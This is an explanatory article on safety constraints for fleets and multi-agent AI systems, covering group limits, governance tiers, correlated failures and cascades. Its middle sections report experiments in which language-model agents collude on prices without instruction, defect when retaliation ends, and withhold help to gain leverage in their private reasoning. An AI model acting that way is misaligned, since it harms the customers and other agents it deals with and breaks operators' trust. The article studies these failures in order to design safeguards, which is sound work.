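# Safety constraints for fleets and multi-agent systems

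## What is a safety constraint on a group of systems?

A safety constraint is a rule that a machine or program must satisfy to avoid causing harm. Engineers and regulators write most such rules for one system at a time. For example, a car must stop within a certain distance, an aircraft part must not fail more often than a stated rate, and a chatbot must refuse to help with a weapon. A group-level constraint is a safety rule that several systems satisfy or break together. "At most 25 drones in service" is one, because nobody can tell whether it holds by examining a single drone. Such rules also exist outside AI. Stock exchanges, for instance, halt trading across a whole market when prices fall too fast. AI developers now face the same kind of problem, partly because firms run many copies of the same software at once, and partly because autonomous programs have begun to interact with one another.

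### Fleets, multi-agent systems and populations

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, in software or in the physical world. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts and observes the result, then starts again. The report covers agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, but notes that self-driving cars and chess engines go through such a loop too.

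Each running copy of an agent is called an instance. Many instances can share the same model and specification, but each has its own context, meaning the instructions and information it has received so far. Two instances of the same agent may therefore be doing different work at the same time.

A fleet is a group of many systems run by one operator, an organisation that can change or stop them. The systems usually run the same software, but they need not interact. Suppose a company rents out 5,000 robot lawnmowers, each of which works in a separate garden and cannot detect the others. They are still a fleet, because one software update can change all of them overnight, and a bad one can break them all.

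A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. Reid and colleagues count any channel between agents as a link, such as a message, a request from one program to another, or a file that both read and write. The agents can have different owners. On an online marketplace, rival sellers' pricing software may react to each other's prices many times a day, even though no seller has seen how a competitor's program works. An operator can also end up in a multi-agent system without deciding to. For example, if a firm builds a help-desk agent for human customers and a customer sends an AI assistant to ask the questions, the firm's agent is now dealing with an agent that the firm neither tested nor controls.

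"Population" is the widest term and means all agents active in a shared environment, whoever owns them. For example, one company's robotaxis in a city are a fleet. They form a multi-agent system with a rival's robotaxis if the cars give way to one another at junctions, and they belong to the population of all automated vehicles on those streets.

In business, fleets without deliberate links between agents seem to be more common so far. Reid and colleagues spoke to marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding software that starts several worker agents on parts of one task. These findings are impressions from a selection of firms in a market that was changing quickly.

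### Per-system requirements and three kinds of group-level constraint

A per-system requirement is a safety rule that an inspector can check by examining one system alone. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal version. An agent is "safe in isolation" if a system containing only that agent is safe on every input. A property is "compositional" if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it. The paper shows that safety is not compositional by constructing pairs of agents that are each safe in isolation but unsafe together.

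The paper accepts that a group of agents is itself a bigger agent, and its results for single agents apply to any group examined as a whole. Viewed this way, a group-level constraint is an ordinary requirement on the bigger agent. In practice, a firm that owns every part can test the whole group as one product, but a firm that owns one part of forty can't, so the distinction between a group-level constraint and an ordinary requirement still matters to that firm.

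Group-level constraints come in three kinds. An aggregate constraint limits a total over the group. If member *i* contributes a load *aᵢ*, then *a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ* must not exceed some limit *L*. Reid and colleagues give a software example in which an organisation allots a team of agents a fixed daily pool of credits for an outside service. Each agent reasonably calls the service whenever a call would advance its own task, but together they use up the pool long before it resets. Every task then stalls, including those of agents that had used very few credits.

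A physical example is the rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator of civil aviation, has proposed for drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. The rule, known as Part 108, would limit the fleet size of operators who fly under a permit, along with the weight of their aircraft and the density of the population below, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). The cap for aerial surveys would be 25 active aircraft, according to *Part 108*, a guide to the proposal by the company Woolpert. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). Under such a cap, an operator who flies a twenty-sixth drone is in breach even if all 26 are identical and none has a fault. Because the cap applies to each operator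 separately, four operators could fly 100 drones over the same county without breaching it, so an aggregate constraint has to specify the group whose total it limits.

A relational constraint limits how members stand in relation to each other. For example, every pair of robots may have to stay more than a set distance apart. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) shows that agents can sometimes enforce such a constraint locally. Each agent runs a controller that deals only with its own possible collisions. The paper proves that no pair in the group collides under four conditions, one of which is that the constraint between two agents is the same from either agent's side. The proof assumes that every agent runs the controller, so inspecting one robot can confirm only part of what the guarantee requires.

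Separation of duties is a familiar relational constraint in software, under which one agent must not both request and approve a payment. Either permission is harmless by itself. Companies have long applied this rule to staff, and Reid and colleagues expect it to extend to agents. A stricter version would also require the two agents to run on different models, since copies of one model tend to miss the same problems.

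An outcome constraint limits a state of the shared environment, regardless of how the members brought it about. Reid and colleagues sketch how sellers in a marketplace that forbids price-fixing could arrive at fixed prices anyway. Each seller tells its own agent to maximise profit. The agents are not told to collude and do not message each other, but each learns from the price history that competitors match a price cut and often follow a rise, and prices settle well above the competitive level. This would not break a ban on messages between sellers' agents, so only a rule about the prices themselves would cover the harm.

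A reservoir is a physical example. Agents that manage power or irrigation draw water for their separate tasks, and the outcome constraint is that the water level stays above a mark. An aggregate constraint against the same hazard could cap the total draw per day. In a drought, the agents can keep within the cap and still empty the reservoir. Total draw is easier to count and to divide among the agents. People care about the level, but it depends on the weather as well as on the agents, so a breach does not by itself identify anyone at fault.

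### What a failure rate per unit leaves out

Take a unit that fails on average once in a million hours. Running day and night, it would go about 114 years between failures, which for most products is a strict standard. Now let an operator run 100,000 of these units at once. Every hour the fleet accumulates 100,000 unit-hours, so the expected number of failures is

100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1 per hour,

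or one every ten hours on average. Over a year of 8,760 hours that makes 876 failures, although no unit has become any worse.

The average holds whether or not the failures are independent, because expected values add. But independence affects how the failures are spread over the year. If the units fail independently and at a constant rate, about one day in eleven passes without a failure. If a single cause can disable many units together, most of the year's 876 failures may happen in one afternoon.

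Checking a per-system requirement gives the same result for a fleet of ten as for a fleet of 100,000. A relational constraint, such as one on spacing, does not account for fleet size either, and an outcome constraint applies only once broken units alter the shared environment, for instance by blocking a road. An aggregate constraint does account for fleet size, because it limits expected failures or expected harm across all the units.

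Dividing this limit by the size of the fleet gives a limit for each unit. If 100,000 units may have only one failure between them every 1,000 hours, each may fail only once in 100 million hours. This figure depends on the size of the fleet, so it can't be derived from the unit alone and must be recalculated whenever the operator buys more units.

Aviation engineers calculate both fleet risk and individual risk when they use the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a draft guide to judging defects in airliners already in service. Fleet risk is the product of how often the defect occurs, the exposure (the number of airplanes, how much they fly and for how long), the chance that the defect leads to an accident, and the severity of the accident. For large airliners, it is expressed as an expected number of deaths. Individual risk leaves out the number of airplanes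 and is expressed as the chance of fatal injury per flight hour. In the simpler version of the method, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), engineers assume that parts fail at random whatever their age. The figure of one quiet day in eleven rests on the same assumption.

Suppose one failure in a hundred among the 100,000 units injures somebody. The fleet then injures about nine people a year, while the risk from any one unit stays at one injury in 100 million hours. The FAA's draft handbook sets a guideline for both fleet risk and per-unit risk, and managers consider the two together when they decide whether a defect is a safety issue. One could argue for using only the per-unit risk, because a person who rides in one vehicle runs the same risk however many others the operator owns. The handbook lacks the force of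 law, and it tells engineers not to use the method to confirm or overturn an earlier certification. A design can therefore keep its certificate even when the size of the fleet makes a defect worth correcting.

### Who is in a position to impose a constraint

To enforce a limit on a total, someone must be able to see the total and have authority over everyone who contributes to it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

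Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can set any rules for them. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared framework, which they negotiate themselves or a mediating party such as a marketplace sets. The framework has a contractual layer, covering obligations, liability and disputes, and a technical layer, covering message formats, identity systems and monitoring. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within one international framework. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that has no central authority. Operators may voluntarily adopt common standards, but nobody is entitled to issue identities to every agent, set rules for the population or enforce a shutdown.

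The pool of credits shows how the tiers differ. Inside one firm, the operator gives each agent a quota and the software blocks any call beyond it. If ten firms draw on one pool, a firm that holds its agents back leaves more for the others, and Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint does not work. The limit has to come from the shared framework, through mandatory quotas or infrastructure that prices or rations each request. In an open environment, each firm can still cap its own agents, but those caps do not limit the total, because any number of newcomers can join and nobody can make them adopt a cap.

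Sellers have little incentive to stop their agents from settling on high prices, because the sellers profit and the customers pay. Reid and colleagues therefore want the marketplace's agreement to make the controls mandatory for every seller.

The tier depends on where an organisation deploys its agents, not on how capable they are, and it can change during operation, as when an agent follows a stranger's link out of the governed environment. Governments have only a small place in the scheme, since Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations and leave legal questions to others. Yet a state can bind operators who have no agreement among themselves, as the FAA's drone cap would. Reid and colleagues also limit their claims to LLM-based agents, but extending the tiers to drones and robotaxis seems fair, because who can bind whom does not depend on whether the agent is a vehicle.

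### Designing, verifying and enforcing

Even with the right party in place, three separate tasks remain. Designing a constraint means choosing the quantity, the group and the threshold, and often dividing the allowance among the members. For the survey drones, the quantity is the number of active aircraft, the group is one operator's drones, and the threshold is 25. Verifying the constraint means producing evidence that the group satisfies it, such as a reliable count of the aircraft or a test of many agents together. Enforcing it means making the group comply in operation, by refusing to activate the twenty-sixth drone or penalising the operator who flies it.

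These tasks can fall to different parties. Under the principle of multi-agent stability in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers set the rules by which agents delegate work and share context. Deployers test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even when each agent has passed its own evaluation. Developers and deployers share responsibility for system-wide controls. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) distinguishes stating a constraint from keeping it in force. Existing safety mechanisms mostly act on one response or one tool call, and do not by themselves maintain a constraint as a task moves between agents, memory and files.

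Defining a constraint, measuring compliance and enforcing it are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. A regulator can write a clear cap on the number of agents in an open environment but have no way to count them, because one owner can pose as many owners. An operator can know exactly how many copies of its agent exist but be unable to stop one running on someone else's computer.

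## Why can safe systems form an unsafe group?

A rule for one system limits what that system may do, and a rule for a group limits which combinations of actions may occur. If all the members obey their own rules, the group can reach any combination of permitted actions, and some of those combinations may be harmful. The group may therefore fail a requirement on the whole even when every member meets its own. *Pandora's Toolbox* proved this with specially constructed pairs of agents, but simple addition is enough to show it.

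Suppose 50 agents share a database that can answer 2,000 requests a second. Each agent may send up to 100 requests a second, and an inspector confirms that every one of them keeps to this limit. On a busy morning all 50 work at full rate and send

50 × 100 = 5,000 requests per second,

which is two and a half times what the database can take. It fails, although all 50 inspection reports were correct.

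With 20 agents, the same limit would always have been safe, because 20 × 100 is exactly 2,000. Adding a twenty-first agent makes a failure possible, even if it is identical to the other 20. The problem can also stay hidden for months. If the 50 agents usually send 30 requests a second each, the database receives only 1,500 and runs without trouble. Testing one agent would never reveal the problem, and neither would testing all 50 on an ordinary day.

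A group can also be safe when a member breaks its own limit. If one agent sends 500 requests a second and the other 49 send 10 each, the first agent exceeds its limit, but the group's total is only 990.

Let *Aᵢ* be the set of actions that agent *i*'s rule permits, and let *G* be the set of combinations of actions that are safe for the group. The individual rules guarantee a safe group only if every combination of one action from each of *A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ* is in *G*. If the group has a limit on its total load, the agents' maximum permitted loads must add up to no more than that limit.

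### Deadlock between cautious machines

A group of agents can fail by being too cautious to act, as well as by overloading a service. If four driverless cars reach a crossroads at the same moment, one from each side, and each is programmed to always give way to the car on its right, all four will wait. They have broken no rule and will never hit one another, but they block the junction, and an ambulance behind them cannot get through.

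Software agents can block each other in the same way. Suppose each agent must lock a file before changing it, so that no other agent can write to it, and must hold its locks until its task is finished. Agent A locks the customer list and then needs the price list, which Agent B has locked. Agent B needs the customer list to finish, so both wait indefinitely. Testing each agent alone doesn't reveal this problem, because no other agent holds a lock.

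Programmers can prevent such a deadlock by making every program lock files in the same order. Alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order both work, but mixing them does not. An agent that follows one order perfectly can therefore be safe among agents like itself but deadlock with an agent that follows the other.

### Shared resources and rational choices

In both examples of deadlock, all the machines would gain from a way out. A shared resource, by contrast, can fail because each user does better by taking more. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play several games with this structure. In one of them, the payoffs are the same as if each of three players could keep one unit of money or pay it into a common pot. The pot grows by half, and the players split it equally.

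Suppose three players each have one unit of money, which they can keep or pay into a shared pot, and each unit paid in returns half a unit to every player. A player who pays in loses half a unit whatever the others do, so each does better by keeping the money. But if all three keep it, each ends with 1 unit, whereas if all three pay in, each ends with 1.5. Economists call this a social dilemma, and call the selfish choice "defecting". Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four social dilemmas. When the game lasted a single round, every model always defected, regardless of its size or whether it used step-by-step reasoning.

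Most real resources last longer than one round, and their users can talk to each other. The Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim) includes both features. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five agents, all copies of one language model, a shared lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses.

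So five agents can each take 10 tons every month. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake, and each ends up with 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught in a year.

Piatti and colleagues ran 15 models through this scenario and two equivalent ones, about a pasture and a river. The best model of the time, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and most of the smaller models destroyed it in the first month or two. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined a group of four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%.

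Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of a large catch, so greed alone does not explain them. When they asked single models to choose a catch in isolation, even the best picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. To that extent, the 2024 results show weak agents failing to manage a shared lake, which is less surprising than a failure among competent ones.

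A replication offers a better test of composition, because it mixed models. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, first ran the lake with five copies of one model. Groups of GPT-4-turbo and groups of DeepSeek-V3 both lasted the full 12 months with almost the maximum catch, while groups of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, lasted one month. The researchers then combined them:

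| Group of five agents | Average survival (maximum 12 months) |
|---|---|
| 5 GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 |
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 |

Groups of GPT-4-turbo copies and groups of DeepSeek-V3 copies have indistinguishable survival times. But when each group includes one careless member, one group collapses and the other survives. An evaluation that uses only copies of the same model would miss this difference. There were few runs, so the exact averages matter less than the pattern.

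One month of overfishing can ruin a group even if every agent then returns to its usual catch. Suppose a full lake holds 100 tons of fish, four agents take 10 tons each, and the newcomer takes 20. The remaining 40 tons double to 80, so the sustainable catch falls to 40 tons in total, or 8 each. If all five agents now take 10 tons each, which was sustainable when the lake was full, the stock falls to 30 tons and recovers to 60. The next month it falls to 10 and recovers to 20, and in the fourth month the agents empty the lake. This example is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the experiments. In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini cut its catch after the others objected, and the stronger agents sometimes took less than their share to let the stock recover.

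By 2026 the models had become much more capable, but not uniformly more cooperative. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of its choices and GPT-5 Nano in 1.5%. Gemini 3 Pro typically cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. These rates are consistent with the universal defection in *CoopEval*, because players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other. But Tewolde and colleagues also found that cooperation from repeated play deteriorates sharply when partners vary, as they normally do in an open environment.

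Lack of skill no longer explains all failures. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied collaboration in which helping another agent has no downside for the helper, and examined 8,807 private reasoning notes from 45 runs. In most of the models that cooperated badly, the notes contained deliberate strategies, such as withholding something to gain leverage. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, almost never reasoned this way and did poorly because it lacked skill. The notes may rationalise choices rather than cause them, although the patterns were consistent across runs.

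Agents can also reject a remedy they found themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim so that the five agents write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can penalise excessive catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. In the hardest setting, the lake cannot support all five. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted those laws down. Selfishness alone does not explain the votes, because the agents voiced ethical concerns throughout and sometimes sacrificed themselves.

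### High prices without an agreement

The owners of a shared lake want the agents to cooperate, but petrol station customers don't want competing sellers to cooperate, because that means higher prices. Reid and colleagues sketch a case in which sellers' agents arrive at high prices without colluding. German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, are a close counterpart.

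The mechanism depends on how fast a competitor reacts. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, earning €100. One cuts its price by 2 cents and attracts enough drivers to sell 1,800 litres, so it earns €144 a day until the other station matches the cut. Both then sell 1,000 litres at a margin of 8 cents and earn €80 each. The cut brings a day of extra profit if the rival's manager checks prices once a day, but almost nothing except a lower margin if the rival's software responds within minutes. Software that learns from its own results can discover this without any contact between the owners.

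Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, analysed a model in which two sellers each choose a program that sets their price in response to the other seller's price. In every equilibrium, where neither seller would gain by switching programs, both expect to earn more than they would under competition. At least one eventually earns close to what a monopolist would, or more.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this effect in real prices. German fuel stations must report price changes in real time to a public authority, so the researchers had detailed prices for every station in the country. They did not know which stations had bought the software. In a later version of the paper (Assad and colleagues, 2021), they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded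 to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed suddenly within four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in mid-2017.

Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. To separate the software's effect from these differences, the researchers predicted whether a station would adopt it from the share of its brand's stations that had. A brand's decision to support the software should not depend on the quality of one local manager. They then compared stations with competitors in the same postcode area to stations with none, and separately compared areas with two stations according to whether neither, one or both had adopted.

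The estimates changed as the paper went through revisions, and other authors quote different versions:

| Version | Average rise in margins after adoption | Rise where all local competitors adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues (2020) | 9%, only at stations with competitors | 28% (two stations) |
| Assad and colleagues (2021) | about 9% | about 38% (two stations) |
| Clark and Ershov (2023) | about 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

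Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, wrote their summary, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, when the paper was about to appear in a journal. By then the researchers had also changed their method, which used four signs of adoption, including responses to oil prices and local weather, and identified only about 20% of stations as adopters. The abstract of the published article, Assad and colleagues (2024), gives no percentages but reports the same pattern, that margins in markets with two or three stations rise only if all of them adopt.

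This pattern matters more for group-level safety than the exact percentage. In the 2021 version, average margins did not change significantly at stations without local competitors, or in markets where only one of two stations adopted. A regulator who examined one adopting station next to a conventional competitor would have found nothing to object to.

The timing supports the explanation that the programs learned. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then, stations had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the fuel brands or software firms. The researchers could not observe which software a station used, so it is unclear whether the effect arises between any two learning programs or mainly between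 copies of the same one.

Simulations suggest that automated pricing can keep prices high, but that this depends partly on whether sellers use similar algorithms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) let pairs of learning algorithms compete for 250,000 rounds. Prices stayed above the competitive level only when both sellers used algorithms from one family, which give a bonus to options they have seldom tried. With other algorithms, and with most mixed pairs, prices ended up close to the competitive level.

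*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language-model agents learned to divide a market and earn more than they would have by competing, although nobody had told them to collude. The agents chose how much to produce rather than what to charge, so the experiment is similar to the fuel case but does not replicate it. The paper also cites work in which populations of agents developed a collective bias that the agents did not show when tested alone.

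### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The junction, the lake and the petrol stations correspond to the three types of failure in a widely used classification from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The report sorts failures by the agents' goals and how people intend them to behave. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

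Whether a failure is miscoordination or conflict depends on the goals involved, so the same event can be either. The database overload is miscoordination if one firm owns all 50 agents that cause it, but conflict if 50 firms own one each and every firm wants as much capacity as it can get. The remedy may also differ, since a single owner can change all the agents' instructions.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which can lead to any of these failures:

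- Information asymmetries: agents know different things. For example, none of the 50 agents can see how many requests the others are about to send.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents or their connections can greatly change what the group does. This factor includes failures that spread between agents or strike many similar agents at once.
- Selection pressures: training and competition can favour undesirable behaviour, as when station owners keep whichever pricing program earns the most.
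- Destabilising dynamics: systems that adapt to one another can create feedback loops, in which each reaction provokes a larger one.
- Commitment and trust: agents may miss a benefit because they cannot make believable promises. Five fishers might all hold back if each could rely on the other four.
- Emergent agency: a group can have goals or abilities that none of its members has. Several agents can each complete a harmless piece of work that contributes to a harmful whole.
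- Multi-agent security: interaction creates new ways to attack a system, for example through one compromised agent that the others trust.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the German fuel market as its example of collusion, citing the 2020 figures of 28% and 9%. It concludes that the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms learned to collude. This is a reasonable reading of the pattern, but the report's summary omits that the 28% applies only where both stations had adopted the algorithms.

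Pierucci and colleagues object that a classification of what can go wrong does not show which rules of interaction are sufficient to cause a failure, or whether the danger begins only above a certain number of agents. In the database example that number is 21, and finding it required a calculation about the whole group. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise argue that wide deployment can produce collective capabilities that nobody can predict by examining a model. They want governance of models to continue, but they also want governance of agents and the organisations that provide them.

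Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of having many agents, such as greater robustness. They also exclude risks that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system. Their classification therefore gives no estimate of how often groups of safe agents are unsafe.

### Could a better rule for each agent remove the problem?

One could argue that the agents in all these examples had the wrong rules. If 100 requests a second is too many, each agent should have a lower limit, and nobody needs a rule for the group.

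Suppose the rule lets each agent send up to *r* requests a second, whatever the others do. Then *n* agents can send *n* × *r* requests a second, which exceeds the database's capacity of 2,000 when *n* is greater than 2,000/*r*. A limit of 40 lets 51 agents overload the database, and a limit of 1 lets 2,001 agents do so. Only a limit of zero is safe for a group of any size, but then no agent can use the database.

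A limit of 40 per agent protects the database from 50 agents, and an inspector can check each agent separately. But that limit, like the failure rate allowed to each unit in a fleet, comes from dividing a group limit by the size of the group, so the reason to believe that these checks make the group safe depends on the whole group.

A more flexible rule might require each agent to slow down whenever the database responds slowly. Computers on the internet similarly send data more slowly when they detect congestion, so such rules can work on a very large scale. But the response time depends on the total that all the agents send, so the rule refers to that total indirectly. And as with the shared pool of credits, an agent that ignores the rule can take the capacity that the others give up.

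GovSim seems to contain the best evidence for the objection. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The idea comes from the moral question "What if everybody does that?" With the added sentence, groups survived four months longer on average. In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, the same change took GPT-4o-mini groups from surviving one month to surviving the full 12, and raised the catch from 20 tons per agent to 120, with no change to the model itself.

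That sentence, however, is about the whole group. The amount in it is the sustainable limit, which the simulator recalculates from the state of the whole lake. The researchers gave each agent information about the group and a reason to consider the group's behaviour, and the agents acted on both. The sentence failed with some models, including Llama-2, whose groups still collapsed in the first month.

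Some purely individual rules do prevent a group harm. For example, a law could forbid petrol stations from charging more than 5 cents above their own cost. An inspector could check each station separately, and margins could not rise above 5 cents however the programs interacted. But the law would also forbid a remote station with high running costs from charging a higher margin, even without collusion. In the earlier notation, a strict enough rule shrinks each set *Aᵢ* until every combination is safe, but it also removes many harmless combinations.

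Clark and Ershov describe a more selective option. Authorities could test a pricing program before its release by feeding it simulated competitor prices, and flag it if it punishes every price cut. The authority would examine one program at a time, but the rule would still concern how sellers interact, because it forbids a way of responding to competitors.

Better rules for individual agents also require every owner to adopt them. Tewolde and colleagues point out that prompts and training that encourage cooperation work only if users or developers choose to apply them. They propose changing the game so that even a selfish agent does best by cooperating. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a mediator publicly promises to cooperate for both players if both let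 it decide, and to defect for a player who is the only one to do so. Letting the mediator decide then never earns less than defecting, and it earns more when the other player does the same. Mediators like this and contracts with agreed payments were the most effective of the four mechanisms the researchers compared.

The agents' character still matters under such arrangements. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports a proof by other researchers that no mechanism can make selfish agents fully cooperative when contracts cannot cover every situation. Agents can close the remaining gap in cooperation by giving weight to the group's welfare, which requires them to take the other members into account.

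## Why do failures in a fleet arrive together?

In the examples so far, groups failed even though every machine in them worked as designed. Machines also break, and in a fleet many can break within the same hour. In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as a software flaw or a power cut, disables several systems. In a cascade, one system's failure spreads to others through the links between them.

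Suppose a bad update stops 300 delivery robots at once. This is a common-cause failure, and it would happen even if each robot worked in a different town. If one robot stops in a narrow corridor and blocks the robots behind it, that is a cascade. A wider corridor would prevent the cascade but not the common-cause failure.

### Correlation and the size of a bad day

Suppose a fleet has *n* units and each fails on a given day with probability *p*. As before, the expected number of failures is *n* × *p* whether or not they are connected. The spread around this average depends on the pairwise correlation *r*, which is 0 if the failure of one unit has no connection with the failure of another, and 1 if the two always fail together. If every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the number of failures is

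*n p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1) *r*].

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent units. The term (*n* − 1) *r* appears because each unit can fail together with any of the *n* − 1 others. A large fleet has so many pairs of units that even a weak correlation matters.

Take 1,000 units that each fail with probability 0.001. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day is from the average:

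| Correlation *r* | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.0 |

The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 10 around an average of 1 means that most days have few or no failures and a few days have very many. For example, a correlation of 0.1 arises if a shared cause occurs on about one day in 100 and gives each unit a 10% chance of failing. About 100 units fail on that day, and none fail on the other 99. If failures were independent, ten or more would occur on the same day only about once in nine million days.

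The correlation alone is not enough to tell how bad the worst day is. A second fleet might lose all 1,000 units once in 10,000 days and otherwise have only independent failures, at a slightly lower rate than before. It would have the same average number of failures and the same correlation of 0.1. An operator can prepare to lose 100 robotaxis by keeping spare cars and a large repair crew, but the spares don't help if they have the same flaw as the rest.

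Correlation also weakens backups. If two independent units each fail with probability *p* = 0.001, both fail one time in a million. If their failures have a correlation of *r* = 0.1, the probability that both fail is *p*² + *r p* (1 − *p*), or about one in 10,000, 100 times higher. This is why the stricter version of separation of duties runs the two agents on different models.

### Cascades and the branching ratio

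The branching ratio *R* is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure causes *R* more, these cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

The total is 2 at *R* = 0.5 and 10 at *R* = 0.9. When *R* is close to 1, small changes have large effects. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20. When *R* is above 1, the sum has no limit. Some cascades still die out early by chance, but the others grow until few units remain for them to reach.

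The branching ratio, *R*, depends on conditions as well as design. A robotaxi that breaks down on an empty street blocks nobody, but at rush hour it may trap several others. An operator who measures *R* on quiet days will therefore underestimate it for busy ones.

A common cause and a cascade can also combine. If a power cut stops 50 robots, and every two stopped robots (including blocked ones) block one more on average, about 100 stop in all. In a similar but smaller case in San Francisco in 2026, holiday gridlock drained the batteries of several Waymo robotaxis, which then blocked traffic themselves (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

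### A theory of shared shocks among AI agents

Banks and their regulators have long studied losses that arrive together, because a bank can survive a few bad loans but not thousands in the same month. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this work to fleets of AI agents that run on one foundation model, a general-purpose model on which developers build many products. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but do not speak for it. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative rather than estimated from real agents.

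Their first result concerns a common shock, such as a faulty model update. In each period, an agent's harm is the sum of its share of the shock and its own bad luck. Nagaraj and Lee judge a fleet by its expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst periods, for example the worst 5%. For a very large fleet, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

*M* × *s*/*w* + *m*,

where *M* is the harm from the shock, *s* is the probability of a shock, *w* is the share of periods that count as worst, and *m* is the average harm from bad luck.

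In one example, a shock does 1 unit of harm to each agent and strikes in 3% of periods, while bad luck adds 0.15 on average. Average harm over all periods is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. The worst 5% of periods include every period with a shock, so shocks strike in 3/5 of them and average harm there is 3/5 + 0.15 = 0.75. Adding agents evens out the bad luck but doesn't reduce the average harm from shocks. Without the shock, harm in a huge fleet would be close to 0.15 even in the worst periods.

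This result requires that each agent's own bad luck is independent of the others' and that shocks are no more frequent than the periods that count as worst. It holds for any shared cause. A similar result for loan portfolios is more than 20 years old. Whether it matters for AI depends on how often a shared model causes a shock and how much harm the shock does, both of which are inputs to the theory. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that these are the hardest quantities to estimate, since an operator may have seen one fleet-wide failure or none.

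For cascades, they place the agents in a random network. Each agent has *c* links on average, and a compromise, such as a successful hack, crosses each link with probability *q*, so the branching ratio is *R* = *c* × *q*. Below 1, a compromise that starts with one agent reaches only a few others, however large the fleet. Above 1, it can reach a share *S* of the fleet, where

*S* = 1 − e^(−*RS*).

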